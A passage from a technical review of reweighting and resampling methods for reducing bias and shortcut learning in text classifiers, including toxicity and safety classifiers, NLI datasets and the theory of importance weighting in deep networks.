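The choice of identity terms affects the tests as well as the training. A common fairness metric, the counterfactual token fairness gap, is the average absolute change in a classifier's score when one identity term replaces another in a text, as when "women should rule the world" becomes "men should rule the world". Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, used word vectors to expand ten known pairs of terms into a longer list. The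 gap on toxic comments was 0.008 with ordinary training and 0.009 with extra training examples made from the ten pairs. The longer list reduced it to 0.005, but the test swaps came from that same list. Masking every listed term reduced the gap to zero by construction, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how a classifier treats terms that are not on the list.

### Google's safety classifiers

Companies use safety classifiers to screen the messages people send to a language model and the model's replies. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce bias in such classifiers without retraining them. They trained a small random forest to combine the outputs of three existing classifiers, 34 numbers per text, into new scores for harms such as hate and violence.

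They re-weighted the forest's training data by slices, where a slice is all the texts about one subgroup, such as Jewish or female. The method, Fair Data Reweighting, starts from a first version of the forest and calculates a loss L for each slice. For safe texts, L is the average harm score, and for unsafe texts it is 1 minus that average. The method then draws extra training examples from slice i with a probability proportional to

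exp(β · Lᵢ)

and adds them to the original data with a weight λ. A larger β concentrates the extra examples on the slices where the forest does worst. At β = 50, a slice whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 148 times as many draws.

The test consists of sets of texts that differ only in the subgroup, such as requests for a good Chinese, Indian or Italian restaurant. Sturman and colleagues calculated the variance of the scores within each set and averaged it over all sets. This average counterfactual variance fell by 66% for hate and 62% for violence. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier finds harmful texts without flagging safe ones. This area fell by 1.8% for hate and 0.1% for violence on the original test set. On the counterfactual set, it rose by about 14% for hate and 11 to 13% for violence, for which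 the paper gives two figures.

Uniformly smaller scores can't fully explain the fall in variance, because the precision-recall figure also changed. Multiplying every hate score by 0.58 would reduce the variance by 66%, but it would leave the ranking of the texts, and therefore the precision-recall figure, unchanged. The score for a question about advice for someone "coming out as gay" fell from 0.50 to 0.02, while scores for some threatening requests rose from about 0.1 to about 0.9.

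It is unclear how much of the gain comes from re-weighting, because the baseline forest was trained only on the original texts, while the improved one also had copies rewritten for other subgroups. The closest thing to a separate test varies only β, on unsafe texts about sexual orientation. The largest difference between subgroups' average scores fell from 0.122 at β = 1, where the draws are nearly even, to 0.074 at β = 50. This suggests that concentrating on the worst slices helps, at least for that category.

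The forest could also switch to less biased inputs. In the baseline, two biased outputs of the existing classifiers, "identity_attack" and "sensitive_topic", accounted for over 70% of the hate score's feature contributions. The improved forest relied on them less. Sturman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach could fail if all the useful inputs shared the same bias.

### The effect on missed toxicity

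Making a label independent of a group lowers the predicted risk for groups in which the label is common. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured the harm in *Reweighting is not Harmless* by applying Kamiran and Calders' weights to simulated data with accurate labels. When 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority were true cases, the share of the minority's cases that the classifier missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

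Ionescu and colleagues show that, in a logistic regression that includes the group as an input, the weights shift a group's log-odds by the overall log-odds minus the group's own log-odds. The shift was −0.26 in that simulation, and the same formula gives −2.5 for Wikipedia comments containing "gay". A text classifier can also use the rest of the comment, so the effect on its errors may be smaller, but the shift is in the same direction.

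A test on real comments supports the same conclusion. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Each comment's weight was inversely proportional to the number of comments with the same combination of identity and label, with a cap of 50. Without the cap, every combination would have the same total weight, so the weighting also raises the weighted share of toxic comments far above the original 8%.

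Two of the metrics come from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), which argues for measures that do not depend on a chosen threshold. BPSN AUC is the probability that a toxic comment without the identity scores higher than a non-toxic comment that mentions it. It is low when a classifier over-flags the identity. BNSP AUC is the probability that a toxic comment mentioning the identity scores higher than a non-toxic one without it, so it is low when a classifier underrates attacks on the group. The error gap is the error rate on comments that mention the identity minus the rate on comments that mention none, at a threshold of 0.5. Each cell gives the value before and after re-weighting:

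| Identity | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Error gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.78 → 0.88 | 0.95 → 0.83 | 19.9 → 21.7 |
| Black | 0.76 → 0.82 | – | 16.7 → 22.8 |
| Muslim | 0.82 → 0.91 | – | 9.3 → 6.9 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.80 → 0.92 | – | 16.5 → 12.6 |
| Christian | 0.91 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.83 | 3.8 → 1.7 |
| Female | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.95 → 0.85 | 3.6 → 4.1 |
| Male | 0.87 → 0.93 | 0.96 → 0.86 | 5.1 → 5.9 |

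BPSN improved for every identity, and BNSP fell wherever there were enough toxic comments to measure it. AUC within each identity's comments did not change. The weights therefore seem to have lowered the ranking of comments that mention an identity without making the model better at telling the toxic ones from the rest. Overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926, and the error gap grew for four of the seven identities.

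Re-weighting also made some of the model's mistakes more confident. The share of harmless comments mentioning white people that had a predicted probability of toxicity above 0.99 rose from zero to 3.8%. One of them was "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks." Surana also measured the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. For comments about white people, this error tripled relative to the error for comments that mention no identity. Small groups inflate such estimates, but that does not explain the increase, because the group was the same size before and after. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test comments, so they leave out variation between training runs.

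Large language models that classify text from a prompt no longer flag much harmless text just because it contains an identity term. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four current models on 421 HateCheck templates, each filled in with seven groups in turn. Most differences between groups in false positives disappeared when the wording was identical, and much of the apparent over-flagging came from reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes only for some groups. But two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. They often described hatred of women as personal dislike. A definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not significantly reduce either gap.

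Balancing identity terms would probably not fix this error and could make it worse. In Jigsaw, "female" appears in 0.50% of toxic comments and 0.37% of all comments. Fine-tuning on weights that equalize these rates would lower the toxicity scores of comments about women, and these two models already score attacks on women too low.

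## When balanced data still produces a biased model

Weights can balance a short list of identity terms almost exactly. Serrano and colleagues tried to balance thousands of ordinary words at once, then checked whether models trained on the weighted data still tended to predict the labels those words had gone with before weighting. Most of the models did. This result is the most direct challenge to re-weighting, which assumes that a model won't learn a correlation once the weights have removed it from the data.

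### How these weights differ from Schuster's

Serrano and colleagues give every example i a number zᵢ and convert these numbers into shares of the total weight with a function called softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The shares qᵢ are always positive and add up to 1, so an optimiser can change the z values freely. Training multiplies each example's loss by qᵢ times the number of examples, which makes the average multiplier 1. For every word, the target share of each label is 1 divided by the number of labels, or a third for SNLI and MNLI and a half for QNLI and QQP.

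Schuster's multiplier, 1 + α, can't fall below 1, but a softmax weight can get arbitrarily close to zero. Softmax weighting can therefore balance a word by nearly discarding the typical examples as well as by boosting the counterexamples. Its objective doesn't penalise uneven weights, and it covers the words of both texts in a pair, whereas Schuster's weights depend only on the claim.

These weights brought the words in SNLI, QNLI and QQP closer to balance but moved those in MNLI further from it, so MNLI was dropped from the experiment. The re-weighted SNLI was still not well balanced, since 70% of the average gap in label shares remained. However, the words most strongly tied to a label, which the later test relies on, often became much more balanced.

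### Testing for bias with ordinary test data

The Symmetric test set uses specially written examples to measure reliance on phrases. Serrano and colleagues wanted a test that works on ordinary test data, where the words still predict the labels. For each label, they took the 50 words most strongly associated with it in the training data, leaving out very common words. In SNLI, these include "outdoors" and "person" for entailment, "nobody" and "cat" for contradiction, and "friends" and "sad" for neutral.

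They then sorted the test examples containing these words into two sets, one where a word appears with its usual label and one where it appears with a different label. An example with several of these words can belong to both sets. A model that has learned the association should be more accurate on the first set.

A permutation test checks whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Suppose 15 test examples contain "nobody", ten labelled contradiction and five labelled something else. A model gets 12 right, including all ten contradictions. If the 12 correct answers had fallen on the 15 examples at random, the probability that they would cover all ten contradictions is

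C(10, 10) · C(5, 2) / C(15, 12) = 10/455 ≈ 0.022

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This probability is the p-value. Pooling all the words gives one test per model. With a separate test for each of 150 words, some would look significant by luck.

A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a bias, not the size of the bias. If a model is 92% accurate on 500 usual examples and 88% accurate on 500 unusual ones, p is about 0.02. With 5,000 examples in each set and the same accuracies, p is about 10⁻¹¹.

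### What the models learned

Serrano and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large for 15 epochs, or passes through the training data, with three random seeds for each version of each dataset. They also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word. The LSTMs had no pre-training, and even their word vectors came only from the dataset. If the LSTMs are biased too, pre-training can't be the only cause.

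| Model | Dataset | p-values, ordinary training | p-values, re-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | SNLI | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵, 1.1 × 10⁻²³, 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| RoBERTa-large | QNLI | 0.0057, 0.024, 0.053 | 0.37, 0.76, 0.26 |
| RoBERTa-large | QQP | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶, 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰, 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰, 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LSTM | SNLI | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
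| LSTM | QNLI | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| LSTM | QQP | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

On SNLI and QQP, the evidence of bias remains overwhelming after re-weighting. Validation accuracy changed by only a point or so.

The paper does not give the accuracies on the two sets, but how far the gap shrank can be estimated roughly from the p-values. Both versions of a model are tested on the same examples and have similar overall accuracy, so the gap is roughly proportional to its size in standard errors, which can be calculated from the p-value. For RoBERTa on SNLI, the gap averages 10.7 standard errors before re-weighting and 7.6 after, a fall of about 30%. On QQP it falls from 9.4 to 6.0, about a third, although one of the three re-weighted runs was nearly as biased as the average run without re-weighting.

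Re-weighting reduced the model's bias, but by much less than it reduced the imbalance in the data. On QQP, the weights removed about 70% of the average imbalance in the words and perhaps a third of the accuracy gap.

The LSTM results are less consistent, and each comes from a single run. Re-weighting helped a lot on QNLI but barely helped on SNLI. On QQP, the evidence of bias became stronger, although Serrano and colleagues say the LSTMs' p-values generally rose, which would mean weaker evidence.

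RoBERTa on QNLI is the exception. Its bias was weak before re-weighting, and the test no longer detects any afterward. The same test shows a clear bias in the LSTMs trained on QNLI, so its examples can reveal one. A plausible reason is that pre-training makes RoBERTa good enough at this task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, that it relies little on individual words. It would then also make few errors, which would give a test based on errors less power to detect a small bias.

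The permutation test can't fully separate learned bias from difficult or mislabelled examples. SNLI's premises are descriptions of photographs, which rarely show what someone's favourite thing is. A hypothesis with "favorite" is therefore usually neutral, and the exceptions may be poor-quality examples. Serrano and colleagues raise this as a problem with the training data, but it also applies to the test data. If the share of wrong labels were two percentage points higher in the unusual set, an unbiased model would score two points lower there, and with 5,000 examples in each set that alone could produce a p-value of about 0.0004. Label noise doesn't explain why the gap shrank after re-weighting, but it could explain part of the remaining gap. Measuring how often people agree with the labels in each set would help show whether it does.

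### Too few counterexamples

Weights can't add variety. Balancing "nobody" in SNLI means giving each of its 13 counterexamples about 364 times the weight of a contradiction example.

Over 15 epochs, giving a pair of sentences a weight of 364 affects training about as much as presenting it 5,460 times at normal weight. A large network can memorise the 13 pairs, which brings its loss on them close to zero but teaches it little about how to treat "nobody" in a new sentence. The 2,368 contradictions still expose it to many different ways "nobody" can contradict a premise. Serrano and colleagues suggest that this greater variety helps models generalise better to the usual label, even when the total weights are equal.

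If this were the main problem, the remaining bias should be worst for words with very few counterexamples. The pooled test gives one p-value for all the words together, so it can't show this pattern. Results for each word, sorted by number of counterexamples, would be more informative.

### Balanced words in unbalanced combinations

Serrano and colleagues also checked what their weights had done to bigrams. They drew 200 at random from each dataset, choosing among those that occur at least once with every label, and measured the average gap between each bigram's label shares and those of the whole dataset:

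| Dataset | Average gap for bigrams, before | Average gap for bigrams, after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.059 | 0.122 | 107% |
| QNLI | 0.134 | 0.173 | 29% |
| QQP | 0.215 | 0.224 | 4% |

Weights that made single words less predictive had made pairs of words more predictive. A small invented dataset shows how this can happen. All 80 hypotheses contain "nobody", "sleeps" or both:

| Hypotheses containing | Contradiction | Other label | Other label, each weighted 4 |
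|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" only | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| "sleeps" only | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| "nobody sleeps" | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Before re-weighting, "nobody" and "sleeps" each appear in 40 contradictions and 10 examples with the other label, so each word predicts contradiction 80% of the time. The bigram "nobody sleeps" appears in 10 of the contradictions and all 10 of the other examples, so it is evenly split. Giving those 10 other examples a weight of 4 balances the words, because each now has a total weight of 40 for each label. But the bigram now has a weight of 10 for contradiction and 40 for the other label, so it predicts the other label 80% of the time.

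The individual words still predict the label, too. When "nobody" appears without "sleeps", the label is always contradiction. A model that can recognise the combination can learn this rule, with an exception for "nobody sleeps". The exception seldom applies in new sentences, so the model will treat "nobody" much as before. Softmax weights could also balance this dataset by reducing the weights of the 60 single-word examples almost to zero, which keeps the bigram balanced but effectively discards three quarters of the data.

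The rise in the measured gap may overstate the problem. Many random bigrams are rare, so their label shares depend partly on chance. Uneven weights increase this noise by reducing the effective sample size. If the labels were random, the average gap would be inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size, so cutting that size to a quarter would double the gap, which is about the increase seen on SNLI. Some of the new associations may therefore be due to chance in a few heavily weighted sentences. A model can memorise these associations, but they won't systematically favour a word's usual label in the test data.

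Balancing bigrams as well as single words would only shift the problem to longer phrases. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, use a four-example sentiment dataset in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but the word pair determines the label. A model can memorise the pairs and then fail on "not very good". Re-weighting cannot fix this because each pair occurs with only one label.

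Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that if a dataset balances every combination of words, up to the length of its longest text, then identical texts occur equally often with every label, so a model has nothing left to learn. They doubt that there is a useful level of balancing between too little, which leaves some shortcuts, and too much, which removes the signal. They also argue that models need some defaults, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift, because texts rarely spell out their full context.

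This argument is weaker for fact verification than for sentiment. In FEVER, the aim is for the claim alone to be uninformative about the label, while the claim and evidence together determine it. The Symmetric test set meets both conditions, since every claim appears equally often with each label and a careful reader can still answer using the evidence. Weights alone can't make FEVER's training data meet them, because a claim that occurs with only one label has no example with a different label to give more weight to.

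### Why a network that fits everything may ignore the weights

Even with plenty of counterexamples and balanced bigrams, the weights might make little difference to the final model. Modern networks are usually over-parameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example. If a network assigns a probability close to 1 to every correct label, its loss is close to zero under any set of finite weights, so the weights no longer force a trade-off between examples.

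The one-parameter model of "did not" had to make the same prediction for all 100 claims because its input was the same for each. BERT can tell those claims apart by their other words and eventually fit all of them.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a model predicted each class. The effect faded as training continued, and the final models' predictions showed no clear relation to the weights. On a typical test image, 82% of the cat-and-dog models trained with different weights agreed on the label. Models that differed only in their random seed agreed 78% of the time.

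The reason lies in the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Let m be the log-odds that a two-label model gives to the correct label. Once the model is confident, its loss is approximately e⁻ᵐ, and multiplying the loss by a weight w gives

w · e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln w)

A weight of w is equivalent to lowering the log-odds by ln w. A weight of 364 lowers them by 5.9, which is a large change when the model's log-odds are around 2, a probability of 0.88. But once a model fits every example, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the log-odds without limit. When they reach the hundreds, a reduction of 5.9 hardly matters.

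The boundary of a linear classifier ends up as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side, which makes it a maximum-margin classifier. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple argument for why weights don't move the boundary. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies don't change its distance to the boundary.

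*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to weights that change during training, as long as they settle at positive values. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) The proof is easiest to follow for a linear model with a squared-error loss and more parameters than examples. Each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights change only the proportions in that combination. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one combination, added to the starting parameters, fits every example perfectly. Any weighting that reaches a perfect fit from the same starting point therefore produces the same model.

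Zhai and colleagues prove that, for the same loss, the outputs of very wide neural networks trained with sample weights also converge to those of ordinary training. Their proof relies on such networks behaving almost like linear models throughout training. BERT and RoBERTa are not networks of this kind, so the theorem gives reason to expect the effect of the weights to fade in them but does not prove it.

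### Early stopping, regularisation and other losses

The theorems describe what happens after very long training. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, show that linear models approach the maximum-margin classifier extremely slowly. Their bound on the remaining distance is proportional to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The weights affect how quickly a model approaches this classifier, and they also have a lasting effect when no linear boundary can separate the classes.

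Stopping early is therefore one way to preserve the weights' influence. Another is regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting the training data too closely. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which keeps parameters small, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Unlike dropout, an L2 penalty limits how far the log-odds can grow. But the penalty's strength then partly determines how much the weights matter, and nobody has a principled way to choose it for this purpose. Zhai and colleagues prove that the penalty must be large enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse.

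Wang and colleagues blame the loss function and replace its exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/mᵃ, where m is an example's log-odds and a is a positive constant. Multiplying this by a weight w has the same effect as dividing m by the a-th root of w. When a = 1, a weight of 4 makes an example count as if its log-odds were a quarter as large, however large they become. In image experiments, their re-weighted loss beat re-weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 points of accuracy, but they did not test it on text. Under their theory, the weights should also be much stronger than in simple balancing. In the setting they analyse, an imbalance of 10 to 1 requires a weight of about 1,000.

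For text, the best evidence on early stopping comes from MultiNLI (MNLI) and four give-away words: "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided the data into six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of these words, and measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst. Their main method, group DRO, increases the weight of the group with the highest loss during training.

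Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, later repeated the comparison with five runs per setting. Both teams also tried fixed equal weights for the six groups, which they implemented by drawing examples from small groups more often. These are BERT's accuracies on its worst group:

| Experiment | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
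|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, near-perfect fit to training data | 65.7 | – | 66.4 |
| Sagawa and colleagues, early stopping | 66.0 | – | 77.7 |
| Sagawa and colleagues, wider search of settings | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 67.6 | 69.6 | 78.0 |

The results for group DRO fit the theory well. It gains less than a point when BERT fits almost all the training data, but nearly 12 points when training stops early. A stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT on this task, although it did help on images.

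Fixed weights did little even with early stopping, losing 1.6 points in one study and gaining 2.0 in the other. A shortage of counterexamples is unlikely to be the reason, since 3,513 of the MultiNLI training examples containing one of the four words are not contradictions, compared with 11,158 that are. Balancing the labels among these examples would leave an effective sample size of about 7,200, compared with 29 for "nobody" in SNLI.

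Equal group weights balance the labels, but they also raise the share of the total weight on examples with a negation word from 7% to 50%. Sagawa and colleagues noticed that BERT overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Schuster's weights and softmax weights are not set to give words a particular frequency, so they may not cause this failure.

### What this predicts for three epochs of fine-tuning

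Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for only three epochs, so the weights should still matter, because BERT hasn't yet fitted all the training data. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training on MultiNLI after a few epochs, BERT still got 8.5% of the training examples wrong, and 21.4% of those in the worst group. Byrd and Lipton found that BERT's predictions took over 100 epochs to settle under their more extreme weights. The 3.3-point gain that Schuster and colleagues reported for BERT on the Symmetric set is therefore compatible with the theory.

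The theory also predicts that this gain would shrink if BERT trained on the same weighted claims for 50 or 100 epochs. Testing this would take little compute and would show whether re-weighting depends on a stopping point that people chose for other reasons.

Training for 15 epochs may not explain the bias in the re-weighted RoBERTa models, because the number of epochs alone doesn't show how far training went. Serrano and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the lowest rate that Idrissi and colleagues tried for BERT. With batches of the same size, 15 epochs at the smaller rate move the parameters about as far as three epochs at the larger one. Without the training accuracy, we can't tell whether the models had trained long enough for the effect of the weights to fade. Even if they hadn't, scarce counterexamples and predictive word combinations could explain the remaining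 bias.

### Large language models

Much larger models can still learn shortcuts during fine-tuning. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. The first task was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. The second was to decide from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender.

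In the biased training data, one value of the shortcut appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. The test data reversed this pattern. These are average AUC scores, where random guessing gives 0.5:

| Training | Maths grading | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Fine-tuned on biased data | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |

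The two tasks differ in where the shortcut comes from. On the occupation task, the models did reasonably well before fine-tuning and learned to rely on gender from the biased data. On the maths task, they already followed the user's opinion, so fine-tuning on biased data added little. Fine-tuning on balanced data worked on both tasks, even though the models had learned the maths shortcut earlier.

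This is good evidence that balanced data can produce a much less biased model, but the conditions were easier than those Serrano and colleagues faced. There was one known shortcut with two or three possible values, and the balanced data contained plenty of real counterexamples. Weighting the biased occupation data to balance it would be a harder test, since it would leave only 19% of the effective sample size.

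Matton and colleagues also corrected the biased models without retraining them. They rewrote each test example with every value of the shortcut, then averaged the model's predictions across these versions. An equally weighted average raised AUC to 0.945 on occupations, the same as balanced training, and to 0.676 on maths. The method requires a known shortcut that can be edited without changing the correct answer. Swapping the gender in a biography leaves the person's occupation the same, but removing "did not" from a claim reverses its meaning.

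*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) also re-weights training examples, but without phrase counts. It scores each example partly by whether its gradient, the change it would make to the model, would also improve reasoning on validation data. It then multiplies the example's loss by exp(−λS), where S is the score and a high S marks a likely shortcut. This can catch word combinations that nobody listed. But the weights are still positive multipliers on the loss, so if they settle during training, the argument about networks that fit everything applies to them too.

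Serrano and colleagues concluded that debiasing must address more than the data, and one recent method changes the model after training. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtract a model's original parameters from its fine-tuned ones, split the difference into components and keep only the largest. On the CivilComments toxicity data, this reduced the accuracy gap between groups by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. They propose that fine-tuning stores much of the shortcut in the smaller components. In a control experiment where a shortcut was the only thing to learn, removing those components made the model behave as it had before fine-tuning.

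## Compared with changing which examples are sampled

Instead of changing how much each example counts, researchers can change how often the model sees it. In the running example, 100 training claims contain "did not", 80 of them labeled REFUTES and 20 SUPPORTS. There are several ways to give the two labels equal influence:

| Method | REFUTES claims | SUPPORTS claims | Claims per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
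| Re-weighting | all 80, weight 1 | all 20, weight 4 | 100 |
| Repeating (over-sampling) | all 80 | all 20, four times each | 160 |
| Dropping (under-sampling) | a random 20 | all 20 | 40 |
| Weighted sampling | about 50 draws | about 50 draws | 100 |

Weighted sampling draws each example with probability proportional to its weight and puts it back after every draw. Filtering instead removes the examples that are easy for a simple model, on the assumption that a shortcut solves them.

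Some methods called "reweighting" work by changing which examples are sampled. Idrissi and colleagues use the term for weighted sampling, and the Fair Data Reweighting that Sturman and colleagues applied to safety classifiers works mainly by drawing extra examples.

### The same loss on average

The weights in the example add up to 160, so weighted sampling picks any one REFUTES claim with probability 1/160 and any one SUPPORTS claim with probability 4/160. If R and S are the average losses on the two kinds of claim, the expected loss of a draw is

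80 · (1/160) · R + 20 · (4/160) · S = 0.5R + 0.5S

Re-weighting picks every claim with probability 1/100 and multiplies its loss. With the weights scaled to average 1, they are 0.625 and 2.5, and the expected loss is

80 · (1/100) · 0.625R + 20 · (1/100) · 2.5S = 0.5R + 0.5S

The two are equal whatever the model's parameters are, so the gradients are also equal on average. If every training step used the whole dataset, the choice of method would not matter. But people usually train with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch, and the two methods' estimates vary by different amounts.

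### Rare examples and large steps

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, work out the difference for two groups. Let f₁ and f₂ be the groups' shares of the data, a₁ and a₂ the shares they should have, and g₁ and g₂ their gradients. The average squared gradient of one draw is

weighted sampling: a₁g₁² + a₂g₂²

re-weighting: (a₁²/f₁)g₁² + (a₂²/f₂)g₂²

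The variance is the average squared gradient minus the square of the average gradient, which is the same for both methods. In the one-parameter model of "did not", when the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, the gradient is −0.5 for a REFUTES claim and 0.5 for a SUPPORTS claim. The variance is 0.25 with weighted sampling and 0.39 with re-weighting, which is 1.56 times as large.

Kish's formula shrinks the effective sample size for these weights by the same factor. The two factors always match when the gradients are equally large and average zero. For "nobody" in SNLI, balancing reduces the effective sample size from 2,381 to at most 29, so the variance on those examples would be about 80 times as high with re-weighting.

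If someone balances only that word and trains in batches of 32, one of its 13 counterexamples appears about once in 1,300 batches. Its weight of 364 is then more than ten times the combined weight of the other 31 examples. With weighted sampling, a counterexample appears in about a quarter of the batches, at normal weight. Many training programs also cap the size of the gradient, which would shrink the rare steps that re-weighting depends on.

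An and colleagues show how large steps can lead training to the wrong solution. Their simplest model has one parameter θ and a loss with two valleys. The deeper valley, at θ = 1, belongs to a group that makes up 10% of the data but should make up 60%, so its weight is 6. At a step size of 0.5, each step on an example from this group multiplies the distance from the bottom of the valley by 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, so the parameter lands twice as far away on the other side. From θ = 1.1, five such steps take it to −2.2, past the other valley at θ = −1, and it then settles in that valley. With weighted sampling, steps on this group are six times as frequent but a sixth as large, and each one halves the distance.

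An and colleagues' stability condition gives a largest safe step size near θ = 1 of 2 with weighted sampling and 1/3 with re-weighting, because the weight of 6 reduces it by a factor of 6. They also find that re-weighting with very small steps can still favour the worse valley if the important group is rare enough. The example shows a way re-weighting can fail but not how often it does, since fine-tuning BERT differs greatly from this one-parameter problem and the Adam optimiser adjusts its own step sizes.

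Their experiments with real data involve two groups and no text. In one, a model predicts whether a bank's clients will subscribe to a deposit, using data with 4,640 "yes" and 36,548 "no" cases. Averaged over ten runs, AUC was 0.928 with ordinary training, 0.931 with re-weighting and 0.952 with repeated "yes" cases. All three versions trained for five epochs. If repetition made the two groups equal in size, each epoch had nearly 1.8 times as many steps, so longer training may explain part of the gain. In the other experiment, on house prices, repeating examples gave a mean squared error 12% lower than that of the best of three re-weighted versions. That network trained for 400 epochs, so a shortage of steps is less likely to explain why re-weighting did worse.

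### How much dropping loses

Dropping examples avoids large weights but discards data. In the "did not" example, it keeps 40 claims, while re-weighting gives an effective sample size of 64. When two labels are balanced exactly, dropping always keeps at least half the effective sample size of re-weighting, because the small number of counterexamples limits both methods, however many typical examples there are.

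Idrissi and colleagues tested dropping and weighted sampling, but not loss weights, on four datasets with known groups. On MultiNLI, these are the six groups based on labels and four negation words, and on CivilComments they combine toxicity with mentions of identities. These are BERT's accuracies on the worst group, averaged over five runs. The last two columns are averages over all four datasets, two of which contain images:

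| Training | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Change without early stopping or strong regularisation | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.6 | 61.3 | −9.4 | 39 |
| Weighted sampling, groups | 69.6 | 72.0 | −12.0 | 33 |
| Dropping, groups | 68.9 | 71.8 | −1.5 | 5 |
| Weighted sampling, labels only | 68.0 | 67.5 | −6.5 | 39 |
| Dropping, labels only | 64.9 | 51.2 | −8.5 | 19 |

The smallest MultiNLI group has 1,521 examples, so discarding examples until all groups are the same size leaves 9,126 of 206,175, or about 4%. Worst-group accuracy is still within a percentage point of that achieved by weighted sampling. By Kish's formula, weighting the groups equally would reduce the full dataset to about 27,800 effective examples, so the loss in effective examples from discarding data is closer to two thirds than to 96%.

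The differences on MultiNLI are too small to rank the methods. Its labels are already almost balanced, so dropping examples to balance them removes only 309. Training on the remaining data still scores 2.7 points below ordinary training, even though the data is practically the same. That gap must come mostly from tuning and chance, which also makes the 2-point gain from weighted sampling doubtful. The gain of more than 10 points on CivilComments is much more convincing.

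Weighted sampling also discards data when training is short. Idrissi and colleagues calculate that their best model for one image dataset trained on only 44% of the majority examples in three epochs. Their best weighted-sampling model on MultiNLI trained for two epochs. If an epoch has as many draws as the dataset has examples, that model trained on about 64% of the largest group, while each example in the smallest group came up about 45 times. A network can easily memorise sentences repeated that often, just as it can memorise sentences with large loss weights.

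With longer training, dropping examples has a clear advantage. Unlike positive weights or extra copies, it can move the boundary of a maximum-margin classifier, because it may remove the examples closest to it. This fits the fourth column of the table, where only dropping by group remains effective without early stopping or strong regularisation. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for linear classifiers, equalising group sizes by dropping examples reduces the error on the worst group if the data has heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common.

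### A direct comparison on biographies

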